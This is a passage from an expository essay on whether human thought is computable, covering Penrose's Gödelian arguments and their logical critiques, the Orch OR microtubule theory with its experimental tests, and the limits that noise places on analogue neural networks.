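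In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose tried to answer this objection by imagining a community of robot mathematicians. He considered only a finite set of their most trusted assertions, and thought that only a "conspiracy" could prevent every computable safeguard from removing the errors among them. A suitable safeguard does exist, because the set is finite and a program could store a list of its errors. But the robots would also have to know which program that was, and they can't work that out just from knowing that one exists.

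### Can we follow rules that we could never understand?

Penrose's other two possible objections are that the algorithm behind mathematics is too complicated to understand, and that we cannot know what it is or does. He argues that F consists of axioms and rules. Mathematicians would see that each axiom was true and would not rely on rules they found "fundamentally dubious", so they could see that F was sound.

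Chalmers calls this one of the least convincing parts of the book. The computation might be a simulation of an entire brain that takes a statement and answers yes or no. Logicians can convert any such program into a system of axioms and rules that gives the same results, but a single rule may be as complicated as the whole simulation. People could follow such rules without doubting them, because they would be unaware of them. The AI models that now prove theorems are a familiar example of this complexity, since nobody can inspect their billions of numerical weights and confirm that every statement they would output is true.

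Penrose concedes that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible, but he finds it far-fetched. It would have to handle subtleties beyond the usual axioms of set theory, and these made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, which he believes is not computational. But this ability might itself be an algorithm that evolved because it was useful for hunting, making tools and living with other people. Penrose's objection also applies to his own view, since our ancestors didn't need a non-computable process for set theory either.

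Penrose also complains that critics imagine one mathematician who knows a "personal algorithm", when he means the methods that mathematicians share. These are easier to know, and textbooks state many of them. But the textbook methods don't include every axiom that mathematicians might one day accept, and Penrose's argument has to cover those too. His replies make it seem strange that mathematicians would use an unknown and complicated algorithm, but they don't rule it out.

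### "Suppose that I am F"

Penrose put a more careful argument near the end of the logical part of *Shadows of the Mind*. It doesn't require anyone to examine F and see that it is sound. "I am F" is short for "F contains every method of mathematical proof that is open to humans":

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. I trust my methods of proof, so on this supposition F is sound. The larger system F′, which is F with "I am F" as an extra axiom, is then sound too.
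3. So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. F′ contains all my methods as well as the assumption that I am F, so it should be able to prove G(F′).
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to every other formal system.

Most reviewers of the book overlooked this argument. Chalmers thought it was much better than the earlier ones and admitted he could see no obvious flaw. If it works, nobody could even discover by experiment that human mathematical ability matches a particular program.

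Chalmers eventually located the fault in the second step, where the mathematician claims to know that their own reasoning is sound. McCullough (1995), who reviewed the same book in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, suggested the central idea. Suppose Anna is certain that she never believes a contradiction. She draws obvious conclusions from her beliefs, she is aware of what she believes, and she knows both things about herself. Consider the sentence "Anna does not believe this sentence". If she believed it, she would believe that she doesn't believe it. She would also be aware that she does, so she would believe a contradiction. Since she is certain that this never happens, she concludes that she does not believe the sentence. But that is what the sentence says, so she now believes it and therefore believes a contradiction.

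Gödel's methods make Anna's sentence precise, and the derivation never assumes that she is a computer. Chalmers therefore argued that Penrose was wrong to blame his contradiction on the assumption "I am F", because a similar contradiction arises without it, from the claim to know for certain that one is sound. Chalmers concluded that we may be sound but cannot know it "unassailably".

Penrose replied that a system can consistently treat its own assertions as true if it asserts only one kind of statement, that a particular program never stops. He imagined a system that asserts every true statement of this kind and no false ones. Without contradiction, it can also conclude that everything it asserts is true, as long as it does not assert that conclusion. Anna's sentence is not about a program that never stops, so the system may not assert it. Penrose says he restricted his own argument in the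 same way.

The example shows that self-trust can be consistent, but it doesn't fully repair the argument, because the restriction applies only to what the system finally asserts. The reasoning behind those assertions still uses "I am F" and "F′ is sound", which are not statements that a particular program never stops. Penrose therefore needs rules for reasoning about the truth of one's own beliefs that avoid paradoxes like Anna's and still allow each of his steps. He wrote that he would welcome a professional logician's opinion on this.

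### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole-number equations. He added that both might be true.

An absolutely unsolvable problem is one that people could never solve by any method, even with unlimited time and memory. The statements in Gödel's theorems are not unsolvable in this sense, because a stronger system can often prove them. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, which also reasons about sets of numbers, can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on.

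One of Gödel's alternatives must hold if everything idealised humans could prove about whole numbers is true. If some machine could list everything they could prove, that list would have a Gödel sentence, which is true but not on the list, so no human could ever prove it. Nobody could disprove it either, because it is true, so it would be absolutely unsolvable. If no machine could produce the list, the mind surpasses every machine.

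Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical problem is absolutely unsolvable. According to Cheng, he thought that creativity in inventing new axioms distinguished people from machines, and he shared the mathematician David Hilbert's optimism that mathematicians can eventually answer every question. But he admitted that he had no convincing argument for either belief. He claimed to have established only that the mind surpasses every machine, or that some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, or both.

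Logicians have since examined this claim formally. The mathematician William Reinhardt worked with a system that adds to arithmetic a symbol for what an idealised human could know. Its rules say that logical truths are knowable, that whatever follows from knowable statements is knowable, that everything knowable is true, and that if something is knowable, then the fact that it is knowable is knowable too. The system also has a symbol for truth. Reinhardt and the logician Timothy Carlson obtained these results:

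| Claim about an idealised human mind | Result under these rules |
|---|---|
| Either no machine matches the mind, or some arithmetical truths are unknowable to it | Reinhardt proved it |
| There is a particular machine that the mind can know to match it | Reinhardt refuted it |
| Some machine matches the mind | Reinhardt showed that the rules cannot refute it |
| The mind can know that some machine matches it | Carlson showed that the rules cannot refute it |

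Here a machine matches the mind if it produces exactly the statements that the mind could know. The second and fourth claims differ, although they look similar. Somebody can know that one of a million lottery tickets will win without knowing which one. Similarly, an idealised mathematician could know that they are a machine without being able to know which machine they are. This is an exact version of Benacerraf's conclusion, and it shows that the incompleteness theorems don't prove what Lucas wanted, at least under these rules.

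These rules are too simple for Penrose's 1994 argument because their symbol for truth cannot apply to statements that mention truth. Gödel had hoped that a solution to the paradoxes about such statements would give "a clear proof that mind is not machine". The philosopher Peter Koellner examined Penrose's argument in a richer system, which uses a theory of truth by Feferman and allows statements about truth to refer to themselves. Cheng reports that Gödel's disjunction is still provable there, but Penrose's argument for the first half of it fails. Within arithmetic, the system can neither prove nor refute either half. Logicians disagree about which of several theories of truth is best, so a defender of Penrose could look for another one in which the argument works, but nobody has yet found one that is generally accepted.

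### Savelyev's attempts to repair the argument

In a 2018 paper, the mathematician Yasha Savelyev tried to improve on both Penrose and Gödel. He argues that at least some human thought processes are non-computable. He replaces Gödel's theorem with a direct construction about Turing machines, and considers a person who answers written questions in a controlled setting. He concludes that the person, as part of this arrangement, cannot be both computable and sound. Savelyev assumes only that certain answers are true, not everything the person says. This is a weaker assumption than Penrose's, but a mechanist can still reject it, because Savelyev's theorem is equally compatible with a computable person who sometimes gets those answers wrong.

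In *Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems*, Savelyev (2022) studies machines that correct their mistakes, the case Turing had pointed to. Such a machine may assert a statement and later withdraw it. Its stable output consists of the statements it asserts and never withdraws afterwards. Savelyev proved that both incompleteness theorems also hold for any stable output that includes Peano arithmetic and is 1-consistent. Such output always omits some true statement of arithmetic and cannot include a proof of its own 1-consistency. Lucas's remark about self-correcting machines is therefore partly right, but only under a stronger condition than consistency.

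Savelyev applies this to all the arithmetic that humanity would eventually accept if it kept correcting its errors forever. If this body of knowledge includes Peano arithmetic and is 1-consistent, then either the brain contains non-computable processes or there is a true statement of arithmetic that humanity will never prove. Savelyev finds it implausible that human knowledge would fail to be 1-consistent, since it seems to converge on truth.

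The result has the same form as Gödel's disjunction, so it doesn't establish that the brain is non-computable. It also assumes an imaginary humanity that does mathematics for ever. Any real civilisation will assert only finitely many statements before it ends, and a computer could print that list. Savelyev also gives a general reason to doubt the arguments of Lucas and Penrose. Every step of their procedure for producing a sentence from a machine's specification is computable, so it is hard to see how a person could demonstrate a non-computable ability by carrying it out.

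### What logicians conclude

According to Cheng, most philosophers and logicians are not fully convinced by Lucas's and Penrose's arguments, but they agree less about what is wrong with them. This is partly because the arguments differ. Lucas's has an easily identified gap, since he needs to know that a machine is consistent and often cannot. Penrose's 1994 argument avoids that gap, so its critics have had to examine both the rules for reasoning about truth and what mathematicians can know about their own soundness.

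They also disagree about human error. Turing thought that fallibility was enough to escape the argument. Chalmers grants Penrose that people have a sound underlying competence, even if they sometimes perform badly. Chalmers reasons that if the argument failed only because people are unsound, our mistakes would be essential to our ability to recognise that Gödel sentences are true, and no sound system could match that ability. He finds this hard to believe.

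Feferman, a leading logician, was convinced of "the extreme implausibility of a computational model of the mind", but he wrote that Penrose's Gödelian argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction. He is therefore an exception to Penrose's suspicion that many critics take computationalism for granted and so assume that his argument must contain a flaw. Feferman also found a series of technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. For example, Penrose stated that adding G(F) to a consistent system F always gives another consistent system, which is false if F is Peano arithmetic with the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Feferman thought that Penrose could correct these errors without affecting his main case.

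## Does the brain use the non-computable quantum collapse that Penrose proposed?

Gödel's theorem is Penrose's main reason for thinking that human understanding is non-computable, but it doesn't explain how a brain could achieve such understanding. In the mid-1990s, he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed a physical process that would, called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. They proposed that it takes place in microtubules, protein tubes that help cells, including neurons, keep their shape. A microtubule is about 25 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, and its wall consists of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin.

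The theory is a chain of five claims:

1. Tubulins in many neurons enter a shared quantum superposition, in which each protein has two shapes at once.
2. Something protects the superposition from decoherence, the loss of superposition through contact with the surroundings.
3. After a certain time, gravity makes the superposition collapse, and each tubulin is left with one shape.
4. The outcome follows a law that no Turing machine can compute.
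5. The outcome changes the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, and so affects which neurons fire.

If any of these claims is false, the brain does not work as Orch OR describes. Penrose could still be right about mathematicians, but he would need another mechanism.

### How long a superposition lasts

Objective reduction means that a superposition collapses by itself, whether or not anyone measures it. Mass curves spacetime, so an object in two positions at once would curve spacetime in two ways at once. Penrose argues that this is unstable and estimates how long it can last:

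τ ≈ ħ/E<sub>G</sub>

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. E<sub>G</sub> is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. It is roughly the energy needed to pull the two copies of the object apart if they attracted each other like separate objects. Heavier objects have a larger E<sub>G</sub>, so they collapse sooner. In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber quote Penrose's figures for water droplets. A droplet a thousandth of a millimetre across would collapse in about a tenth of a second, and one ten times wider in about a millionth of a second.

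For the brain, Hameroff and Penrose chose a collapse time of 25 milliseconds because brain activity associated with consciousness often oscillates about 40 times a second. They then worked backwards to E<sub>G</sub>. Dividing ħ by 0.025 seconds gives about 4 × 10<sup>−33</sup> joules, which is about a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature.

The next step is to find how many tubulins have that much gravitational self-energy. According to *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (McQueen, 2023), Hameroff and Penrose assumed that the two copies of each atomic nucleus are 2.5 femtometres (2.5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> metres) apart, the radius of a carbon nucleus. Newton's formula *Gm*²/*a* gives about 10<sup>−47</sup> joules for a carbon nucleus at that distance. A tubulin has the mass of about 9,000 carbon nuclei, so it contributes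 about 10<sup>−43</sup> joules, and the total requires about 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose's own figure is 2 × 10<sup>10</sup>. A neuron contains about a billion tubulins, so if one in a thousand takes part, the superposition extends over about 20,000 neurons by their figure.

Hameroff and Penrose have since considered much shorter times. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review (Ma and Wang, 2026), gives the example of a collapse after a ten-millionth of a second. The superposition then has to survive only that long, but it must include about 10<sup>15</sup> tubulins, or one in ten thousand of those in the brain. The theory also has to explain how such rapid events produce thoughts and perceptions that take hundreds of milliseconds. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that microtubules vibrating at slightly different frequencies produce slow beats, as two slightly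 mistuned strings do.

### Can a warm brain protect a superposition?

Gravity can cause the collapse only if nothing else destroys the superposition first. When a water molecule bounces off an object, its later path depends on where the object was, so the molecule carries a record of the object's position. This is enough to end a superposition of positions for all practical purposes. Ordinary quantum mechanics explains this process, called decoherence, without any new law.

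Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly decoherence would destroy superpositions in the brain. About a million sodium ions enter a neuron when it fires. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and resting, all those ions would be on both sides of its membrane at once, roughly 10 nanometres apart. Collisions with water molecules or other ions would destroy this superposition in about 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds, and the electrical force of nearby ions would do so in about 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance travelling along the tube in a superposition of two places. The nearest ion alone would destroy that superposition in about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds. The brain processes that matter for thought take between 10<sup>−3</sup> and 10<sup>−1</sup> seconds, at least ten billion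 times longer.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied to Tegmark. They accepted that a neuron cannot be both firing and resting for any useful length of time, but said that Orch OR never required this. They also objected that Tegmark's travelling disturbance is not part of their theory. In Tegmark's formula, the time a superposition lasts is inversely proportional to the distance between its two copies. He used 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, but Orch OR separates each atomic nucleus from its copy by only a few femtometres, and that change alone makes the superposition last millions of times longer. Hagan and colleagues also allowed for the way water weakens electrical forces, and treated tubulin as an electric dipole, with positive and negative ends, instead of a single large charge. They calculated that the superposition would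 last 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds.

This is still 250 to 2,500 times too short for a collapse after 25 milliseconds. To explain how a superposition could last longer, they proposed that ordered layers of water and a gel of the protein actin surround bundles of microtubules and keep ions away. They estimated that with this shielding the superposition would last 10 to 100 milliseconds. They also suggested that the cell's energy supply could maintain it, much as a power supply keeps a laser working at room temperature.

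Rosa and Faber replied that the formula of Hagan and colleagues gives a decoherence time of only about 10<sup>−10</sup> seconds with distances like Tegmark's. They also answered the objection that Tegmark's formula implies superpositions disappear faster near absolute zero, the opposite of what physicists observe. They showed that the formula is an approximation that fails in extreme cold, so the objection does not affect its use at body temperature. They concluded that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but still think the brain may use quantum effects.

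Most of the disagreement is therefore about how far apart the two copies are. Hagan and colleagues are entitled to use the distance their theory specifies, but that distance creates a difficulty for the fifth link. Ions destroy a superposition by responding differently to its two states. If the two states are so alike that passing ions hardly respond to the difference, it is unclear how a synapse could. Hagan and colleagues propose that the gel isolates the microtubules during the computation and then turns liquid, so that the result can reach the rest of the cell. That explains when the result could get out, but not how a femtometre's difference grows large enough to affect a synapse.

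More recent calculations by supporters have not closed the gap. In *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, Mavromatos and Mershin (2025) model the inside of a microtubule as a cavity in which tubulin interacts strongly with ordered water, and obtain a coherence time of about 10<sup>−6</sup> seconds. This is 25,000 times too short for the original version of Orch OR, but long enough for the version with a collapse after 10<sup>−7</sup> seconds, provided that 10<sup>15</sup> tubulins in different cells can share one superposition.

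### Light in microtubules

Experimenters have found quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature, outside living cells. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits it at a longer wavelength. Researchers timed this glow to work out how far the absorbed energy travels between tryptophans. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, the distance was 6.6 nanometres. It fell to 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and to 5.8 with isoflurane. Ma and Wang report that ordinary hopping from molecule to molecule does not easily explain the longer distance. They also describe an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which large networks of tryptophan gave off light collectively, an effect called superradiance.

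These results fall far short of what Orch OR requires. The energy travels less than the length of one tubulin protein, which is 8 nanometres, while the theory needs a superposition that extends over thousands of cells. The excited states last about 10<sup>−8</sup> seconds and consist of rearranged electrons. This rearrangement shifts almost no mass, so the states have almost none of the gravitational self-energy that Penrose's formula requires. The researchers attribute the effect of the anaesthetics to a change in how the surroundings screen electrical forces, which is ordinary physics.

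Ma and Wang also discuss experiments on cultured neurons in which Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group reported that vibrations in microtubules influence when neurons fire. The finding bears directly on the fifth link, but other laboratories have yet to establish that the effect is reliable and that it meets the quantum conditions of Orch OR in an intact brain.

### Do anaesthetics work on microtubules?

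Anaesthetics interest Hameroff because they stop consciousness but leave much other brain activity intact. The more easily an anaesthetic gas dissolves in oil, the more potent it generally is, which suggests that these gases all act in similar oily pockets inside proteins. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* argues that the pockets in tubulin are good candidates, because decades of research on other proteins have not produced a unified explanation of anaesthesia. If anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules should make an animal harder to anaesthetise.

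Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this on eight male rats. They gave each rat 4% isoflurane in repeated sessions and timed how long it took to lose the ability to turn over when placed on its back. After several sessions they injected the rats with epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain, and then continued the sessions. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug. After receiving it, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose this ability (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight took longer than before.

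The main weakness is that the sessions with the drug always came second, so the rats may have become used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this could account for at most about 40 seconds of the increase, and concluded that it could not explain the whole effect. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the increase fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, which includes their 40-second estimate. Four rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds, the same amount as in the main experiment. That happened over about 70 days of sessions, much longer than the main experiment lasted, so the match does not show that getting used to isoflurane explains the main result. A group that followed the same schedule without the drug would have shown whether the drug caused the increase.

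*Conscious active inference II*, a 2025 review from the same laboratory, argues that a later study in mice dramatically confirmed the connection. Ma and Wang agree that the study broadly replicated the finding with different drugs, and add that surgical patients who have had similar chemotherapy also seem to respond differently to anaesthetic gases. They still want larger studies from independent laboratories, with the analysis fixed in advance.

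Anaesthetics may well act partly through microtubules. Neurons use microtubules to transport materials, including those that synapses need, so a drug that affects microtubules could change how easily an animal loses consciousness without any superposition. Khan and colleagues accept that such explanations could fit their results, but think the results favour quantum theories because only those theories specifically predicted them. The results give some support to the idea that microtubules matter, but very weak support to a quantum explanation of why they matter, since the experiment measured no quantum property.

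### A search for collapse under a mountain

Physicists have tested gravitational collapse, though only indirectly. The physicist Lajos Diósi independently arrived at a formula like Penrose's and added a detailed account of how the collapse happens. In his version, a random disturbance constantly jostles every particle. Charged particles give off radiation when jostled, so all ordinary matter should emit very faint X-rays and gamma rays.

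In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021), Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues looked for this glow in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead blocks almost all cosmic rays. They recorded radiation in a shielded germanium crystal for about 62 days. They counted 576 events in the energy range they analysed, compared with the 506 predicted by their simulation of known radioactivity.

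The predicted glow depends on *R*<sub>0</sub>, the size of the region over which the theory spreads out each particle's mass. Some spreading is necessary because the formula would make a pointlike mass collapse instantly. For this apparatus, the expected number of extra events is 1.8 × 10<sup>−29</sup> cubic metres divided by *R*<sub>0</sub>³. If *R*<sub>0</sub> is, following Penrose, the distance over which a nucleus in the crystal is naturally spread out, about 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> metres, the detector should have recorded about 144,000 extra events. It recorded far fewer, and Donadi and colleagues concluded that *R*<sub>0</sub> must be at least 5.4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres, about eleven times that distance.

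Later experiments have raised this limit. In *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025) used a liquid-xenon detector built to search for dark matter. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) give the current limit as 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*. Diósi and other members of the Gran Sasso team wrote that article because people had begun to claim that the Gran Sasso experiment ruled out gravitational collapse altogether. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025), for example, describes Diósi's prediction of radiation as refuted. Curceanu and colleagues explain that the experiment excluded only Diósi's jostling combined with the natural value of *R*<sub>0</sub>. Diósi's version survives with a larger *R*<sub>0</sub>, and the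 formula τ ≈ ħ/E<sub>G</sub> "was not tested at all".

A larger *R*<sub>0</sub> would still rule out a version of Orch OR based on Diósi's account. Each tubulin would have less gravitational self-energy, so a collapse after 25 milliseconds would require many more tubulins. McQueen reports that members of the Gran Sasso team calculated the number required as 4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. A whole brain has only about 10<sup>19</sup> tubulins.

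Hameroff and Penrose never adopted that version, as McQueen points out. Penrose explains the missing radiation by proposing that collapse acts backwards in time. In his account, when a superposition collapses, it becomes true that the particle had been in roughly one place all along, so nothing jolts it and it doesn't radiate. This idea is consistent with the experiments, but Penrose has not given it an exact mathematical form, and radiation searches cannot test it until someone does. Other physicists have proposed more detailed models in which collapse doesn't jolt particles. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) presents one that the radiation limits do not constrain.

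A direct test would put a fairly heavy object into a superposition and see whether it collapses when Penrose predicts. Penrose and three colleagues proposed using a tiny mirror with a mass of about 10<sup>−12</sup> kilograms, which should collapse after 2 to 13 milliseconds. By 2021, according to Donadi and colleagues, experimenters had put rubidium atoms into superpositions of places half a metre apart, but each atom has a mass of only about 10<sup>−25</sup> kilograms. They had also put about 10<sup>16</sup> carbon atoms into a collective superposition, but it lasted only about 10<sup>−12</sup> seconds. Curceanu and colleagues still considered a direct test out of reach in October 2026. The 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> tubulins of Orch OR have a combined mass of about 4 × 10<sup>−12</sup> kilograms, several times that of the mirror. A warm, wet brain would therefore have to routinely sustain superpositions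 that physicists cannot yet sustain in carefully isolated equipment.

### Why quantum effects would not be enough

If future experiments found long-lasting superpositions in microtubules and showed that they affect thought, the brain would be some kind of quantum computer. A Turing machine could still simulate it, however slowly, because ordinary quantum mechanics is computable. Rosa and Faber want to keep the idea of a quantum brain but replace gravitational collapse with decoherence, and they accept that this means giving up Penrose's claim that the mind is not algorithmic.

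Even proof that gravity causes quantum collapse would not show that the collapse is non-computable. Donadi and colleagues assumed that collapses happen at random, like radioactive decays, and a program can calculate the probabilities from their equation. Finding the radiation they looked for would have been a great discovery in physics, but not evidence of anything non-computable.

Everything therefore depends on the fourth link, that a non-computable law selects the outcome. Penrose arrives at this by elimination. He concludes from Gödel's theorem that the brain needs an undiscovered law, then looks for a gap in known physics. The only large gap he considers relevant is the collapse of a superposition. He thinks that the surroundings usually hide the new law by causing decoherence first, and that only something as well organised as a brain can use it. In this reasoning, only the Gödel argument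 suggests that the law is non-computable, and most logicians do not find that argument convincing. No experiment has tested that part of the theory, and none can until someone writes down a law that predicts particular outcomes.

Penrose has also found it hard to say what kind of non-computable law would be suitable. The obvious candidate is a law that gives the brain a halting oracle, but Gödel's reasoning applies to machines with such an oracle too. Penrose found that it also applies to a "cautious oracle", which always answers correctly but may report that it cannot answer, or run for ever. He concludes that the mind's real ability must be "something very subtle", and concedes that it is hard to see how a physical theory could include it. A simpler explanation for the difficulty is that the argument proves too much. If it excludes every computable law, it seems to exclude these non-computable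 ones for the same reason, and it is not clear what kind of law would be left.

### What would support or refute each link

Ma and Wang suggest measuring whether different anaesthetics weaken quantum signals in microtubules in proportion to their potency, and whether the signals fade when an animal loses consciousness. Positive results would strengthen the case that quantum effects in microtubules have something to do with consciousness. The five links of Orch OR need more specific evidence:

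| Link | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tubulins share a superposition | Interference between two shapes of tubulin, extending over many proteins in living neurons | Sensitive measurements that find each tubulin behaving independently |
| The brain protects it | A superposition that lasts as long as ħ/E<sub>G</sub> at body temperature | Much shorter lifetimes even inside the proposed shield of gel and ordered water |
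| Gravity makes it collapse | A well-isolated mass that collapses after about ħ/E<sub>G</sub>, when decoherence would take longer | A superposition of that mass that lasts much longer than ħ/E<sub>G</sub> |
| The outcome is non-computable | Outcomes that keep matching an exact non-computable law and differ from the chance predicted by quantum mechanics | A computable law that predicts the outcomes, or outcomes that fit pure chance in every test |
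| The outcome affects firing | Neurons that fire differently when only the outcome of the collapse differs | Neurons that work normally after experimenters destroy the superposition and change nothing else |

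## Could analogue signals, chaos or chance put the brain beyond a computer?

The brain could be non-computable even without Penrose's collapse or any other new quantum physics. The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously, whereas an ordinary computer uses numbers with a fixed number of digits. Brains may also be chaotic, and some of their activity may be pure chance. People have used features like these to argue that a digital computer cannot reproduce a mind.

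### The halting problem in a single connection

Siegelmann's *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit* (1995) described a neural network that could compute more than any Turing machine. Each artificial neuron holds a number between 0 and 1. At every step, it multiplies the values of the other neurons and the inputs by fixed weights, then adds the results and a constant to get its new value. Totals below 0 become 0, and totals above 1 become 1.

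The weights of such a network determine what it can compute. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), a network with whole-number weights is essentially a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. If the weights are fractions, the network can simulate any Turing machine step by step. If they can be any real numbers, including numbers whose digits no program can list, the network can compute more than any Turing machine can.

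The reason is that one weight can hold the answer to every case of the halting problem. Its *n*th binary digit, like that of the wave's height in the Pour-El and Richards example, is 1 if program *n* stops and 0 if it never does. If programs 1 and 4 stop but 2 and 3 do not, the weight begins 0.1001. Doubling it moves every digit one place to the left and gives 1.001…. The 1 before the point means program 1 stops. The network removes that 1 and doubles again to get 0.01…, so program 2 never stops. After *n* doublings it has the answer for program *n*. Siegelmann's actual encoding leaves gaps between the numbers that represent different answers, because the neurons respond too smoothly to separate 0.4999 from 0.5.

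*Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann, 1993) had already described these networks as having unbounded power if they can take exponentially many steps. The weight can then store a table of answers to any set of yes-or-no questions. With a more modest number of steps, the networks solve exactly the problems in a class called P/poly. An ordinary computer can solve these quickly if it receives some advice that depends only on the length of the input. The halting problem belongs to this class if the question about program *n* is written as *n* strokes, because each length then has only one question and the advice can be its answer.

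Davis objected that the network's only non-computability is what Siegelmann put into it. Later research supports this. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes a ranking of such networks by the Kolmogorov complexity of their weights, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the weights' digits. The more information the weights contain, the more powerful the network is. Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) showed that networks whose weights change over time can be just as powerful, but they did not restrict how the weights change, so the answers can come from a non-computable pattern of changes instead.

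### How many digits fit into a voltage?

Siegelmann's theorem assumes no noise. Reading the *n*th binary digit of a quantity requires an accuracy of about 2<sup>−n</sup> of its range. A neuron's voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts. If random fluctuations blur it by 0.1 millivolts, only about 1,000 voltages are distinguishable, and since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, the voltage holds about ten binary digits. For twenty digits, the noise would have to be a thousand times smaller.

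Even without noise, a neuron's voltage could encode only a limited number of digits. Changing a typical neuron's voltage by 100 millivolts takes the charge of roughly 60 million electrons, so the 26th binary digit already corresponds to about one electron. *On the possible Computational Power of the Human Mind* uses Siegelmann's networks to explore what minds might compute, but accepts that noise and limited range restrict the precision of analogue devices.

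Siegelmann argued that infinite precision is unnecessary, because a computation that runs for *q* steps needs only about *q* digits of each weight. This is correct, but a weight with *q* digits is a fraction, and a network with fractional weights can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't. The network surpasses Turing machines only if it can always get more correct digits as it runs longer. By the hundredth digit, it would have to distinguish voltages that differ by less than 10<sup>−31</sup> volts.

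### What noise does to the theorem

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that noise removes the extra power. In their model, noise randomly shifts the network's state at every step, and the network must answer correctly with a probability that stays a fixed amount above one half. However small the noise, such a network can recognise only what a finite automaton can, even with arbitrary real weights and unlimited time. A finite automaton can check whether a string has an even number of 1s, because that takes only two states, one for "even" and one for "odd". No finite automaton can check strings of every length for equal numbers of 1s and 0s, because the difference between the two counts can exceed any fixed number of states.

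In the proof, noise turns the network's condition into a spread of probabilities over many possible values. Two spreads that are almost the same produce any given answer with almost the same probability, so the network can't use them for inputs that need opposite answers. Only finitely many spreads are far enough apart to be useful, and these serve as the automaton's states. The theorem also covers networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as most real neurons do.

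Common types of noise limit a network even more. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, studied Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and so has a small chance of shifting a value a long way. A network with this noise cannot reliably tell whether an arbitrarily long string began with 0, though it can tell whether the string ended with 0. At each step, the noise has at least some small chance *c* of erasing every trace of what came before. After *r* steps, the first symbol's effect has shrunk to at most (1 − *c*)<sup>r</sup> of its original size. If *c* is one per cent, less than one part in 20,000 remains after 1,000 steps.

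Siegelmann later extended these results with Ben-Hur and Roitershtein. In *On probabilistic analog automata* (2003), they proved that noisy analogue machines can compute no more than finite automata "under very mild conditions".

The theorems remove only the advantage that infinitely precise weights seemed to give. They don't make brains weaker than laptops, because a laptop has finite memory and is therefore also a finite automaton, though one with an astronomical number of states. People need not forget how a conversation began, because *c* may be so small that the memory outlasts the person.

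A network with an endless supply of paper might get round them by reading the same weight many times and averaging the results, so that the noise mostly cancelled out. Each extra binary digit would take four times as many readings. If one reading gives ten digits, the fortieth digit would take 4<sup>30</sup>, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, readings, which at a thousand per second would take more than 30 million years. The connection would also have to hold its strength to within one part in a trillion for all that time, and living synapses change constantly.

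Physics probably limits precision even without noise. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) binary digits of information, where *c* is now the speed of light. Otherwise, matter falling into a black hole could violate the second law of thermodynamics. For a 1.4-kilogram brain with a radius of 6.7 centimetres, the limit is about 2 × 10<sup>42</sup> digits. Nobody has tested this limit directly, and noise keeps a real brain far below it. But if it is correct, no quantity in a brain can have infinitely many usable digits.

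Analogue signals might still matter to consciousness for another reason. Campero and colleagues credit Maley with the view that an analogue representation changes in size with the size of what it represents, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer changes with temperature. If consciousness needed representations of this kind, a digital simulation of the brain might not be conscious even if it matched every voltage to within the noise. That would be an objection to computational functionalism, but the brain would still be computable.

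### When a computer runs out of digits

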